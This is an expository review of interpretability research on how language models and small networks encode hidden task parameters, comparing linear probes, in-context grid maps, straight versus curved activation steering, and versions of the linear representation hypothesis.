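Such a network must encode an estimate of the hidden point. To see why, let μ be the average of t unscrambled readings, each with noise σ. For a boundary c·x = b, where c has length 1, the probability that x lies on the positive side is

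P = Φ(√t(c·μ − b)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Inverting this formula turns a probability into a distance from the boundary:

c·μ − b = (σ/√t)Φ⁻¹(P).

Suppose there are two coordinates, σ/√t is 0.1, and the network gives a probability of 84 per cent that x₁ > 0 and 98 per cent that x₁ + x₂ > 0. The first probability implies that the estimate of x₁ is one standard error above zero, at about 0.10. The second implies that the estimate of x₁ + x₂ is about 0.29, so the estimate of x₂ is about 0.19. The two probabilities therefore determine the estimates of both coordinates. Without noise, both probabilities would be 1 and would show only which side of each boundary the point was on.

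If the network converts scores to probabilities with a sigmoid or a similar function, the estimate is also approximately linear in the scores, because a sigmoid has nearly the same shape as Φ. At a given time, each score is roughly proportional to c·μ − b, so changes in x₁ and x₂ move the list of scores in different directions. If the boundaries have random orientations, these directions become perpendicular as N grows. In two dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 0.3 with 6 questions and 0.07 with 100.

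The theorem explains why such a network would keep width and height linearly readable, but it doesn't show that the network uses them as its own variables rather than, say, their sum and difference. With many random boundaries, the scores form an almost undistorted flat copy of the parameter space, in which x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have perpendicular directions, as x₁ and x₂ do. If the questions mostly concerned one direction, they would stretch the copy and could make the directions for x₁ and x₂ far from perpendicular.

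Vafidis and colleagues checked the prediction in recurrent networks with two hidden coordinates. They fitted a linear probe to points from three quadrants of the plane and tested it on the fourth. The median r² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when they fitted the probe to all four. This test is demanding, but like other tests of linear readability, it can't rule out a curved code. For example, the hidden layer could contain curved components that don't affect the output. GPT-2-style transformers gave similar results, and their directions became nearly perpendicular with fewer questions.

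Hong and colleagues' networks learn to predict only the next point instead of answering many questions, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to their rectangles. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that training on next-item prediction could make networks just as competent at many tasks, but they test only networks that receive the correct answers.

### Fixed parameters and changing positions

Plots of hidden states can look alike whether they show a quantity that is fixed throughout a sequence, such as a rectangle's side lengths, or one that changes at every step, such as the current position on the rectangle's outline. The table separates these two kinds of quantity for the tasks in this section.

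| Task | Fixed within a sequence | Changes within it | What the hidden states were compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular path | side lengths | position on the outline | side lengths |
| Questions about noisy readings | hidden point | readings | hidden point |
| Parallel generators | rules of each generator | hidden state of each generator | beliefs about hidden states |
| Walk on a grid of words | which word is where | current word | position of the current word |

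For the last task, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the words visited by a random walk between neighbours, without describing the grid. They then averaged each word's hidden states over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages with PCA.

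As the walk grew longer, the plot looked more like the grid. When the words were arranged on a ring instead, and the model received them as pairs of neighbours, the plot showed a ring. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were still close together, as their meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their assigned positions on the ring.

To measure the change, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the states of neighbouring words:

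E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. This quantity, the Dirichlet energy, reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Accuracy here means the total probability the model gives to valid next words. It rose slowly at first and then faster, and the change came later on larger grids. The researchers took this as evidence that the model first organizes its states to match the graph and then uses them to predict.

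They also scrambled the days of the week on a new ring, and the model learned to predict neighbours on it. The first two components still showed the ordinary weekly order, while the third and fourth showed the new ring, as if the model held both structures in separate directions. However, the ordinary weekly code can produce a similar picture, because its second pair of waves completes two cycles per week and so places days that are three apart, such as Monday and Thursday, next to each other. If the new ring linked days in this pattern, it could appear in the third and fourth components before the model had read any of the new pairs. Checking this would require a plot of states from before the model read them.

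### Where the grid comes from

A much simpler process can solve the task. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), a conference blog-track post, proposes that the model looks up which words followed the current word earlier in the sequence. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier, "bird" is a valid prediction the next time "apple" appears, because consecutive words are always neighbours. Two kinds of attention head can do this together. Previous-token heads copy information from each word to the one after it, and induction heads use that information to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current word.

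In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid normally reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens. The table gives approximate accuracy with the outputs of selected heads set to zero.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 | still visible |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 | disrupted |

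Without the induction heads, the grid remains but accuracy falls by more than half, so the grid alone isn't enough for good predictions. It could still contribute to them, because removing the previous-token heads damages both the grid and the accuracy.

The post also explains how a grid could appear as a by-product. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, the state for each word becomes a mixture of its own vector and those of its neighbours:

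ẽᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i.

When the experimenters applied this formula once to 16 random vectors, a PCA plot showed the grid. The same calculation can be done by hand for a ring of ten words whose starting vectors are perpendicular and equal in length. Mixing multiplies a wave with k cycles around the ring by 1 + cos(2πk/10), which is 1.81 for k = 1 but only 0.19 for k = 4. The two waves with k = 1 then account for about 60 per cent of the variance, so a plot of the first two components shows a ring, even though no step in the calculation infers that the words form one.

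Individual states in Llama fit this account. When "math" followed "plane", its state tended to lie between the average states for the two words. But previous-token heads work from the start of the sequence, while the grid becomes clear only much later, and the post does not explain this delay.

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a possible reason in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They assume that each word attends to certain other words, such as its neighbours, roughly in proportion to how often those words have appeared. They prove that the states for each word then settle towards a single vector, with deviations at position k no larger than a constant divided by √k. Each further layer averages these vectors over the graph, smoothing out differences between neighbours. The grid therefore needs enough context for the averages to settle and enough layers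 to smooth them. The theory takes the attention patterns as given, and its assumptions account for just over 70 per cent of the attention connections in real models.

In a preliminary intervention, Park and colleagues found that changing the states along the leading components affected the model's ability to predict valid neighbours. This is some evidence that the grid plays a role in prediction. However, neighbour mixing also puts information about words into those components, so disturbing them could interfere with simple recall too.

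### Using the grid for another task

If the model had a usable map, it should be able to use it later in the prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three Gemma-3 models and OLMo-2-13B, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was at the start of their own reply. They struggled when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply.

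The states reflected the graph about equally well in both cases, so the models had encoded the structure but failed to use it. Induction circuits would produce the same difference, because the harder version puts formatting tokens between the last word of the walk and the prediction.

A harder test added examples of a rule after the walk, such as moving two places down the grid, and required the models to apply the rule to a new word. Their best accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid was around 40 per cent. Some models exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so they could often learn the rule when the positions were stated. The models' states also reflected the grid less accurately for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk. Commercial models that write out long chains of reasoning had some success but were unreliable.

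### Hidden grids and straighter paths

A model can't predict a pair of words it has never seen just by recalling pairs. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, built such a test for Gemma-2-27B with a 4 × 4 grid of hidden places, each with four words of its own. At every step of a walk through the grid, the model received one of the current place's four words at random. The researchers removed some transitions between particular words from the context, then tested whether the model expected them.

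With long contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the model scored words from neighbouring places above other words even for the withheld transitions, although less strongly than for transitions it could have seen. It must therefore have generalized beyond exact pairs, but it could have done so without a map of the grid, because the four words at each place had related meanings. If an animal word has often followed a food word, a model can predict another animal word after another food word without representing where either place lies. Using unrelated words at each place would make the test stricter.

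Hosseini and colleagues also measured how much the path of hidden states bends from one token to the next. If vₖ is the step from the state at token k to the state at token k + 1, the bend is the angle between vₖ and vₖ₊₁. Straightening is how much the average angle falls from the first layer to a later one. On a 6 × 6 grid with one word per place, paths in the middle layers were 0.75 standard deviations straighter after long contexts than after short ones. For the withheld transitions on the hidden grid, they were 0.6 standard deviations straighter. Across five context lengths, straightening rose with the scores of valid neighbours, with a correlation of 0.99.

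The researchers suggest that straighter paths make the next state easier to predict by extending the current direction. On a grid, the angle could also shrink simply because the states come to form a map of the grid. If successive states are unrelated vectors of equal length, the average angle is 120 degrees, because each step away from a state tends to undo part of the step that led to it. On a perfect map of the grid, a random walk that stays clear of the edges turns by 90 degrees on average, since it is as likely to reverse as to go straight on. The path would be straighter by this measure, but its direction wouldn't help predict the next step. Mixing each word with its predecessor also reduces the angle from 120 to 90 degrees when the words are all different, although this alone wouldn't explain why straightening increases with context.

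This measure describes the path through one sequence, so it doesn't show whether task vectors for different parameter values lie on a line. Question-and-answer prompts are closer to the case of a fixed hidden task. When the model had to name capitals, the path through the formatting before each answer became steadily straighter with more examples, but the path through the answer did not. In a set of riddles, the path through the answer became less straight. The model can therefore infer a fixed task from examples without straightening the path through the answer.

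## Steering along straight and curved paths

A shape can appear in a plot of hidden states without affecting what the network computes. GPT-2's hidden states for the weekdays form a circle, for example, but the model can hardly add days. Steering can show that a network uses certain states, but showing that it uses their shape is harder, because replacing the average state for Monday with the one for Thursday could change the answer whether the weekdays form a circle, a line or seven unrelated clusters.

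In a sharper test, researchers move the state in small steps between the same two endpoints, once in a straight line and once along the curve, and record the output at each step. If the two routes produce different outputs, later layers respond to whether a state is on the curve; otherwise, the bend doesn't affect the output.

### Cutting across the week

Place the seven weekdays evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 51.4 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between two days k steps apart then lies at a distance of

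cos(180° × k/7)

from the centre. This is 0.90 for neighbouring days, 0.62 for days two steps apart and 0.22 for days three steps apart. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the state is therefore at only 22 per cent of the radius. It is 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, and at least 1.15 from the other three days. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, so this midpoint is close to no day at all. Halfway along the arc, by contrast, the state is 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday. Months can be worse, because the midpoint between January and July is the exact centre of the circle, equally far from all twelve.

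The geometry doesn't determine the output by itself. A network that used only the direction from the centre would still output Tuesday and Wednesday, but only along the middle 29 per cent of the straight path. If it also used the distance from the centre, it could output almost anything there.

### One curve for the states and another for the outputs

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts were short sums whose answer is a weekday, a month, a letter or an age, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They proceeded as follows:

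1. They recorded the hidden state at the last token in layer 28 and kept its first 64 principal components.
2. They averaged the states of all prompts with the same correct answer, which gave seven averages for weekdays.
3. They fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through every average. It closes into a loop for weekdays and months and stays open for letters and ages.
4. They fitted a second spline to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for every weekday and one for all other tokens together.

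For the outputs they used the Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q,

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2,

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations matched less well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.53.

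These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because drawing a curve through the states in order can produce them by itself. Suppose the average states for the 91 ages were all equally far apart, so that 40 was no closer to 41 than to 90, and the same was true of the outputs. Measured along a curve drawn through them in order, 90 would still be about fifty times as far from 40 as 41 is. This would happen for both the states and the outputs, so the correlation would be almost 1. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order. For weekdays and months, they took each value's position on the activation curve from its angle in a plot of the first two principal components, which is a better check because the states could have come out in the wrong order.

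### Steering between two answers

Wurgaft and colleagues took up to 50 pairs of values per task, moved the state from the average for one value to the average for the other in 50 steps, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which they call teleportation. Near the middle of the line, tokens unrelated to weekdays sometimes became more likely than any single day.

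As with the inferred means in *The Shape of Beliefs*, the curved path has a built-in advantage because it runs through the average states in between. The straight path's failure is more informative, but it doesn't require a ring. Only a few layers follow layer 28. If they acted linearly on the state, each token's probability halfway along the straight path would be proportional to

√(probability at one end × probability at the other end).

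Suppose the model's state for Monday gives Monday a probability of 0.85, Tuesday 0.02, Wednesday 0.005 and Thursday 0.003, and its state for Thursday gives the same probabilities in reverse order. Halfway between the two states, Monday and Thursday each have a weight of about 0.05, while Tuesday and Wednesday each have 0.01. Tuesday and Wednesday are never the most likely day, so the most likely day jumps from Monday to Thursday. An unrelated token with a probability of 0.06 at both ends still has a weight of 0.06 halfway, which is higher than that of any of the four days.

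The jumps would also occur if the days formed seven separate clusters. They would not occur on a perfectly flat circle if the model scored each day by how far the state points in that day's direction, because Tuesday and Wednesday would then have the highest scores at the midpoint. The jumps therefore suggest that more than two dimensions affect the output, but they don't show whether the states between the averages form a meaningful loop.

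To measure how natural a path is, Wurgaft and colleagues defined its output energy as

E = Σₜ −log Σᵢ √(pᵢ(t) qᵢ(t)),

where p(t) is the output at step t and q(t) is the nearest point on the output curve. Lower is better, and zero means that every output lies on the curve. For weekdays, the curved path scored 0.34 and the straight path 0.93. For ages, the scores were 5.21 and 13.49. On average over the four tasks, the straight path's energy was 2.8 times as high.

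The energy is a sum over 50 steps, so 0.93 is a small departure at a typical step. At such a step on the straight path, the overlap Σ√(pq) between the output and the nearest natural output is about 0.98 for weekdays and 0.76 for ages, compared with 0.90 for ages on the curved path. The energy also doesn't depend on the order of the outputs. A path that gave the natural output for Monday for 25 steps and then the natural output for Thursday for 25 steps would have zero energy, even though it skipped two days.

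### Working back from the outputs

In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 target points along a path on the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started from the straight line between the two averages and could change only the first 32 principal components. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve, using an R² that is 1 for a perfect match. The table compares this R² with that of the straight line.

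| Task | Distance correlation: along curve | Distance correlation: straight | Energy: curved path | Energy: straight path | Reverse test R²: optimised path | Reverse test R²: straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

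This is the best evidence in the paper that the bend matters. The search did not use the activation curve as a target, and it started from the straight line, which made a match with the curve less likely. But the R² counts only the directions in which the activation curve itself extends, so a path could deviate in other directions without lowering it. For ages, more than half of the optimised path's variation is unexplained even within those directions. On every task except weekdays, a small penalty also kept the states about as long as the two averages, which may have helped push the path away from the straight line.

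The order of the days in this test also comes from the fitted output curve. If the distributions for Monday and Thursday don't overlap, the shortest path between them by Hellinger distance goes through an even mixture of the two without passing through Tuesday. The test shows that producing natural Tuesday and Wednesday outputs requires states fairly near the natural ones, but not that the model has to pass through those days between Monday and Thursday.

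### Unequal interventions and a late layer

Wurgaft and colleagues also replaced more of the hidden state on the straight path. They overwrote all 4,096 numbers, whereas on the curved path they changed only the 64 principal components and left the rest of the prompt's state in place. Some of the straight path's unnatural outputs could therefore come from losing information about the prompt.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) confined the straight and curved paths to the same 64 components on the same four tasks. The energies were then nearly equal, at 0.1014 for the straight path and 0.1011 for the curved one on weekdays. On ages, the straight path scored slightly better, 0.188 against 0.208, although the curved path passed through 95 per cent of the ages in between.

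This isn't a clean replication, because Oozeer and colleagues used the version of the model that Meta tuned to follow instructions, and neither route steered it well. For weekdays, only 29 per cent of the paths ended with the intended day as the most likely token, and fewer than 5 per cent of the steps had any weekday as the most likely token. Two routes that barely change the output will have similar energies. The energies Oozeer and colleagues measured are also on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues. The result neither confirms nor rules out the objection. Running both routes in the original model with equal replacements would settle it.

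Oozeer and colleagues also tried to steer without labelled averages or an assumed loop. They trained a small network to arrange hidden states so that the distances between them matched the differences in the model's outputs, then followed the shortest paths in that arrangement. This method replaced the full hidden state. On weekdays it had an energy of 0.0085 and passed through 63 per cent of the days in between. On ages it reliably reached the target but passed through only 14 per cent of the ages in between, and its energy was 0.53, worse than either of the other paths. The researchers can't yet tell whether poor training explains this. For now, steering through every age in order seems to depend heavily on supplying the ages and their order.

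The choice of layer also limits the conclusions. Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 of 32 so that the model would have finished computing the answer. Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the same model's last token from about layer 22, so steering at layer 28 changes an answer the model has already computed. The activation curve there may resemble the output curve mainly because only a few layers separate them. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments change the output directly and that they have not tested quantities used midway through a computation. An offset inferred from examples is such a quantity, but these prompts state the number to add.

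### Grids, cylinders and a car in a valley

Wurgaft and colleagues went beyond one dimension by using the random walks of Park and colleagues, in which a model reads unrelated words placed on a hidden graph. They tested a 5 × 5 grid and a 9 × 9 cylinder, with walks of 2,048 words, and fitted a smooth surface through the average state for each place. On both graphs, distances along this surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output surface. Straight-line distances correlated less strongly, at 0.90 on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder.

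Steering along one coordinate of the grid's surface moved the prediction vertically and left its horizontal position almost unchanged. Steering along the other coordinate did the reverse. Steering along straight paths again made the prediction jump. The model had to learn the grid's structure from the prompt, so this test is closer to a test of latent task parameters than the weekday sums are.

However, the curved path passes through the average states for the words in between, so simple recall could produce much of this result, as it could for Park and colleagues' grid. The researchers also supplied the true grid coordinates when fitting both surfaces. Adjacent places on a grid have no neighbours in common, so an ideal predictor's outputs for them don't overlap. The smooth layout of the output surface must therefore come partly from the supplied coordinates.

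In Llama-3.1-70B, the weekday task showed a second dimension when the prompts were grouped by how many days the question added, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Each group formed its own ring, and the rings together made a rough cylinder. Steering around any of the first three rings kept the days in order, but the outputs became more spread out from one ring to the next. Position along the cylinder could represent either the model's uncertainty or the size of the number added, since the two rise together.

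The last experiment used Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next video frame and studied the 64 numbers it used to encode each frame. A linear probe recovered the car's position with an R² of about 0.95, but the states for different positions formed a curve that almost closed, because frames at the far wall and near the goal had similar codes. Straight-line distances between the states barely correlated with distances along the output curve (0.06).

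Steering along the curve from position −0.4 to 0.4 produced frames of the car moving smoothly uphill. Steering along the straight path produced blurred or ambiguous cars, followed by a jump. Goodfire also reports that some straight paths cross the curve at an unrelated position, where the car then appears. Like the parabola, this representation is curved but can be read linearly, and here the effect of leaving the curve is visible in the frames.

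The frames are the useful evidence, because the paper's other measures for this task are partly circular. Their "output" is a distribution over positions that the researchers calculated from the distances between a state and points on the activation curve, so any search for states that match such outputs will tend to return to that curve. The optimised paths were on average 0.29 from the curve, compared with 2.22 for the straight line. When the target was instead the shortest route between two output distributions, the optimised path left the curve.

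### Why straight blends worked for offsets and radii

Hong and colleagues steered their small networks with linear blends of two task vectors, and the networks generally produced the intermediate offset or radius. This is consistent with the weekday results. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* notes that straight steering works when the concept lies on a straight line. The offsets lay on one, so the straight path between them was also the path along the manifold.

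The radii lay on a bent but open curve. The largest gap between a circular arc and the straight line joining its ends, as a share of that line's length, is

½ tan(α/4),

where α is the angle the arc covers. If the curve of radii resembled a 60-degree arc, the gap would be 13 per cent. From Monday to Thursday the arc covers 154 degrees, and the gap is 40 per cent.

How strongly a successful straight blend supports a straight code also depends on the type of output. The circular network predicts the coordinates of a point. If the computation after the steered layer were linear, blending two states halfway would average the two predicted points. For points at radii 1 and 4 in the same direction, the average lies at radius 2.5, so a straight blend can give the right radius even if the states lie on a strongly bent curve. Weekdays are separate tokens, and averaging the scores for Monday and Thursday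 doesn't usually make Tuesday the top answer. Offsets are also separate tokens, so the success of straight blends there is better evidence for a straight code than their success with radii.

In a simplex of task vectors, blends can be natural states as well, because the network reaches them when it is uncertain. The case for a curved path depends on whether natural states lie between the two ends and how far they are from the straight line. *Curveball Steering* (2026) similarly found that, in language models with up to four billion parameters, its curved steering method improved on straight steering mainly where the activations were strongly curved.

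### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Once curves are allowed, a flexible enough curve or map can make almost any account of a network appear correct. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for causal abstraction, a method of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm stores an intermediate value, such as whether two inputs are equal. Researchers choose a reversible map φ that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to the stored value. They run the network on two inputs, copy the assigned coordinates from the second run into the first, convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish the first run. The test succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would produce with its stored value replaced in the same way. Researchers usually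 require φ to be linear and train it to make these tests succeed.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, a perfect φ exists for any algorithm that solves the task. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one
- no two inputs produce the same state in any layer
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output
- the network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps in order
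- the network itself solves the task.

The map φ can then work like a lookup table. Because each state identifies its input, φ can convert any combination of copied coordinates to a hidden state that gives the required output. The success comes from φ, and the network need not contain the algorithm's intermediate value in any useful form.

Flexible maps also succeeded with networks that couldn't do the task. In one experiment, the task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm recorded the order in which the names appeared. The language model Pythia-410M began to learn this task only around training step 3,000. Yet an eight-layer nonlinear map reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, even when the model's weights were still random. Linear maps came close to that accuracy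 only in the fully trained model.

However, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in φ's training. In a separate experiment on small networks, a nonlinear map failed to align one of three algorithms, and Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's lack of capacity. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn one that works on new inputs.

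A curve through average states has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose researchers fitted splines to the weekdays in the order Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday. The activation spline would still pass through every average, so steering along it would produce natural outputs at those seven points. If the output spline used the same order, the two would agree well. A preference for short curves would rule out the scrambled order, because the straight segments joining the days on the circle would add up to 13.6 radii instead of 6.1. Taking the order from the activations before looking at the outputs, as Wurgaft and colleagues did for weekdays and months, also helps.

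They argue that fitting the curve to naturally occurring activations guards against the failures that Sutter and colleagues describe. This does restrict the curve, because they fix it before any intervention, whereas researchers train φ on the results of interventions. The curve is also far less flexible than a multilayer network. But a spline with one average for every possible answer can still pass the test because it goes through states already known to produce those answers.

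Leaving some values out when fitting the curve would make the test stricter. Researchers could fit a curve through the averages for every tenth age and check whether a point seven tenths of the way from 30 to 40 makes the model answer 37. They could repeat the check with new wordings, and compare the curve with straight segments between the same averages to see whether the bend improves the prediction. In a demanding test of this kind, Hong and colleagues found that a path defined by only the smallest and largest offsets also produced the ones in between.

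## Which versions of the linear representation hypothesis survive

Steering along a straight line makes small networks add intermediate offsets, but it makes Llama-3.1-8B jump between weekdays. Whether these results support the linear representation hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis claims. Lee and colleagues counted 447 papers from 2025 that use the term, compared with 11 from 2023, and found that it has no consistent meaning.

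Lewis Smith distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. A single counterexample, such as the circular representation of weekdays, refutes the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant. To test how networks represent a radius or a mean, we need claims about those parameters that are specific enough to be refuted.

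### Five claims about a parameter

For a fixed network, layer, sequence position and range of parameter values, we write h for a hidden state and h(z) for the average hidden state at parameter value z.

| Claim | Formula | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | w·h + b ≈ z for some fixed w and b | every linear probe misses the chosen error limit on new sequences |
| Evenly spaced line | h(z) = c + zv | h(z + δ) − 2h(z) + h(z − δ) is clearly not zero |
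| Flat subspace | h(z) = c + Ug(z), where U has k columns | the states need more than k dimensions |
| Additive | h(a, b) = c + f(a) + g(b) | h(a, b) − h(a′, b) − h(a, b′) + h(a′, b′) is clearly not zero |
| Straight steering | (1 − β)h(a) + βh(b) gives the same output as h((1 − β)a + βb) | the output skips intermediate values or changes in some other way |

In the flat-subspace claim, g can trace any curve, but researchers must choose the dimension k in advance. Otherwise the claim is trivially true, because the averages for K parameter values always fit in K − 1 dimensions. The additive claim describes a factored code, except that b can be either a second parameter or the current token.

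Noisy data never satisfy these equations exactly, so each claim also needs a tolerance. The definition from Lee and colleagues requires a stated acceptable error, along with the model, layer, feature and set of inputs. Of the five claims, only straight steering tests whether later computation uses the parameter.

The evenly spaced line is the most demanding of the claims about a single parameter's shape. It implies that the parameter is readable and that one dimension is enough. It also gives

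(1 − β)(c + av) + β(c + bv) = c + ((1 − β)a + βb)v,

so a straight blend is exactly the average state for the intermediate value. Straight steering should then work if the network handles that value correctly.

### Why a readable code may be curved or hard to steer

A linear probe can read the radius r from the parabola (r, r²), but the parabola is curved, so a straight blend of two of its states may produce the wrong radius. Steering along a straight line can fail more badly. Suppose a network gives each of seven values its own perpendicular direction. A probe with weights 1 to 7 reads every value perfectly, and it reads 4 halfway between the states for 1 and 7. But if later layers output the value with the largest coordinate, they will output 1 or 7, because the coordinate for 4 is zero.

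Steering along the probe's own weights causes a different problem. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction in which a feature changes the state from the direction a probe uses to read it. For example, let two features have values x and y, and let the state be

h = x(1, 0) + y(1, 1).

A vector that works perfectly as a probe can be a poor steering vector. Suppose the state (x + y, y) encodes two variables, x and y. The probe vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) then read x and y without error. Adding (1, 0) to the state raises x by 1 and leaves y unchanged, but adding the probe vector for x, (1, −1), raises x by 2 and lowers y by 1.

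Yao and colleagues explain this by rewriting hidden states in new coordinates, h′ = Ah, where A is any invertible matrix. A displacement v between two states becomes Av, while a probe w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to give the same readings. Displacements and probes are therefore different kinds of object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length, and identifying one with the other requires choosing how to measure angles and lengths.

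The exact versions of all five claims survive such a change of coordinates if the later layers change to match, but much of the usual evidence does not. For the parabola (r, r²), with r spread evenly from 1 to 4, the first principal component holds 99.9 per cent of the variance. Rewriting the same code as (r, r² − 5r) reduces that share to 62.5 per cent, although all the same linear readouts are still available. A high share of variance is therefore evidence about a code in particular coordinates.

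Whether angles between representations are meaningful depends on where in the network researchers measure them. Inside an attention head, a change to the queries and a matching change to the keys can leave every attention score the same, so the angles between queries can change without affecting the function the network computes. The hidden states that pass between layers don't have this freedom, so angles between them may be meaningful.

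### A formal statement for pairs of words

The formal statement that researchers cite most often comes from Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They study concepts with two values, such as male and female, using pairs of words that differ only in that concept. As Lee and colleagues summarize it, the statement has three parts:

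- the differences between the words in each pair lie in a shared subspace
- a linear probe can measure the concept
- adding a vector can change the concept.

Park, Choe and Veitch unify the three by choosing a suitable way to measure angles, which they call the causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the algebra. Let λ be the model's final vector for a context and γ(y) its output vector for token y. The dot product λ·γ(y) is the token's score. Now replace the vectors with

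ℓ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ and g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀),

where A is any invertible matrix and γ₀ any fixed vector. The new score is ℓ·g(y) = λ·γ(y) − λ·γ₀. The last term is the same for every token, so the model's predictions don't change. The predictions alone therefore can't determine A. Park, Choe and Veitch choose it so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, have perpendicular directions. Their definition also requires that moving along a concept's direction leave the probabilities of such independent concepts unchanged.

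The theory covers only the last layer, whereas probing and steering often work best in the middle layers. The perpendicular directions are also weaker evidence than they first appeared, because later work found that even random concepts have nearly perpendicular directions in high-dimensional spaces.

The bigger limitation for continuous parameters is that each concept has only two values. Any two states lie on a line, so a binary concept can't show whether a code is straight or curved. The word pairs can still test additivity. If "king" minus "queen" equals "man" minus "woman", gender contributes the same displacement whatever the rest of the word means, and the four-state difference in the additive claim is zero.

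### Features with more than one dimension

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledged that the company's original definition of linearity had combined two claims: that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He argued that the second claim matters more. It means that when several features are present, their contributions add, and when a feature becomes stronger, its contribution grows in length without changing direction.

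A circle of weekdays can meet both conditions. The angle gives the day, and the distance from the centre gives the feature's strength. Each day then has its own ray from the centre, which behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. A probe for Tuesday or a vector that steers towards Tuesday can therefore still work. Olah concluded that most interpretability methods could adapt to multidimensional features. But if contributions didn't add and scale, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

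Olah was responding to Engels and colleagues, whose paper was first titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* and later *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. He was not confident that his definition would last, and he warned that the components left out of a clean two-dimensional picture may be essential to the geometry. For instance, Modell and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's representations of the weekdays and months look circular in two components but weave up and down in a third.

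Modell and colleagues write the multidimensional version as

h = Σ ρ_f v_f,

where the sum runs over the features present in the input. The number ρ_f is the strength of feature f, and v_f is a vector of length 1 inside that feature's own subspace. If v_f never changes, the feature is an ordinary direction. If it moves as the feature's value changes, it traces a manifold.

They then add a hypothesis about distances. For nearby values z and z′ at distance d from each other, the cosine similarity between v(z) and v(z′) should depend only on d:

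cosine similarity = G(d²),

where G falls as d grows. Two vectors of length 1 satisfy ‖v − v′‖² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so a small step d in the parameter moves the state a distance of about √(−2G′(0)) × d. The factor is the same everywhere, so distances along the manifold are proportional to distances between parameter values. This replaces an evenly spaced line with an evenly spaced curve.

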